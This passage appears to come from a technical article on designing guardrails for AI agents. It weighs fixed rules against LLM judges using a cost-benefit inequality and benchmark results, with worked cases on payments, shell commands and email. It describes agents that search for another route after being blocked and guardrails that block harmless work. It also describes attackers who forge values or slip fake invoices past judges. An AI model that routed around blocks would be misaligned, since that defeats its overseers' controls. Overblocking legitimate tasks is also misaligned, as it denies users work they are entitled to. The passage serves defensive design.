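These costs and benefits can be put into one inequality. Suppose a rule stops A dangerous calls that the judge would have allowed, each of which would do harm H. It also blocks B harmless calls that the judge would have allowed, at a cost of C each, and its upkeep costs U. The rule is worth having if:

A × H > B × C + U

For the rule in the last row of the table, A is about 0.5 and B is about 5. If we ignore upkeep, the rule is worth having when a dangerous call does at least ten times as much harm as a wrong block. Most developers can't measure these quantities precisely, but they can often tell whether each one favors the rule.

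| Strengthens the case for a rule | Weakens it |
|---|---|
| The harm is hard to undo | The user can easily reverse the action |
| The agent rarely needs the action | Most tasks need the action |
| A developer can list every way to do it | Any script can do it |
| The attacker can't write the values the rule reads | The deciding value comes from untrusted text |
| The ban holds whatever the user intends | The user's request decides whether the action is right |

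Irreversible harm raises H. Anthropic graded sessions on a scale that gives 0 to overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 to leaking a company's entire source code. For actions near 0, a wrong block can be worse than the harm the rule would prevent, so a rule that allows them makes more sense than one that denies them. Preventing one leak that would score 10 can justify many retries.

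If the agent rarely needs an action, B is small. *LEANGUARD* shows the effect in a test with attackers, where the rules let agents read records but not change them. In telecom, where ordinary tasks seldom require changes, the success rate of attacks through the user's own messages fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and agents still completed about 75% of harmless tasks. In travel, the success rate of the same kind of attack fell from 64.3% to zero, but completion of harmless tasks also fell from 66.6% to zero because agents could no longer book anything.

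The next two conditions determine whether A stays above zero when an attacker adapts. That attacker will use any route the developer forgot and forge any value they can write, as happened with the planted transaction records. An incomplete rule can still catch honest mistakes, since an agent that misunderstood a command isn't looking for gaps in the rule. The rule is less dependable against an overeager agent, which may look for another route after a block.

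Some bans apply whatever the user intends, such as a company's ban on turning off security logs. Enforcing such a ban doesn't require interpreting consent, which was the main cause of auto mode's misses. Every call that fits the ban is a violation, so B is zero as long as the rule matches the right calls. A ban on deleting branches is different, because users often want branches deleted.

A judge can be a poor choice even for a policy with many conditions. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails on limits such as maximum amounts, permitted hours and access to a person's own records. Each violation uses a permitted tool, for example to transfer more than the limit, so a list of allowed tools would catch none of them. The best guardrail in the paper, a 14-billion-parameter model trained for this purpose, let a violating call through in 8.2% of the runs that contained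 one and blocked something in 7.5% of the harmless runs. GPT-6-luna, without such training, did worse on both counts, at 16.6% and 15.1%.

Code can compare an amount with a limit exactly. Shang and colleagues trained a model because companies often have their policies only in ordinary language, and because a program may lack some of the facts it needs before the call runs. They agree that a developer who has complete checks in code can use them directly. A model could help draft that code, and people could review it once instead of relying on the model's judgement at every call.

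### A payment, a shell command and an email

A payment meets most of the conditions. Money is hard to recover once sent, usually only a few tools can send it, and the amount is a number in the tool call. An agent that never needs to pay anyone should have no access to those tools. An agent that pays bills could not do its job under such a ban, and even the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues fired on 79.2% of harmless banking runs.

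A limit on the total amount per day is a better fit. Even if an attacker controls the agent completely, the limit caps the loss, whether or not anyone detects the theft. A developer can add the payee rule and have the guardrail ask the user about unknown payees instead of leaving them to a judge. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their judge would not reliably stop a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number.

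Shell commands don't meet the condition that every route can be listed, because a script can do almost anything. The guardrail in *LEANGUARD* blocks commands whose effects it can't determine. In the test with attackers, it blocked 2,728 shell commands for this reason, and the share of harmless file-management tasks that agents completed fell from 22.2% to 3.0%.

The structural rule worth having here is a sandbox, with a judge to review requests to leave it, as in Codex. Text rules have a smaller role. A developer might deny a particular force-push command because agents have run it by mistake, but should not expect that rule to stop an attacker. Rules that approve shell commands need the most caution, since many Claude Code users had written broad permissions.

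Email is harder because agents send it often and can't take it back. A rule can read the recipient's address, but the right recipient depends on the task. Progent's fixed policy failed for this reason in Sequeira and Iqbal's tests, where one address was a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's intended recipient in others. Agent-Sentry's judge could block an email to that address because the user had asked only to delete a calendar event.

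A rule is still useful for data with a known set of permitted readers, such as customer records that must stay inside a company. A readers rule like the one in FIDES can block any email that would send the records to an outside address, whatever the user says. The developer also has to apply the rule to every other tool that can send them, such as calendar invitations and shared documents.
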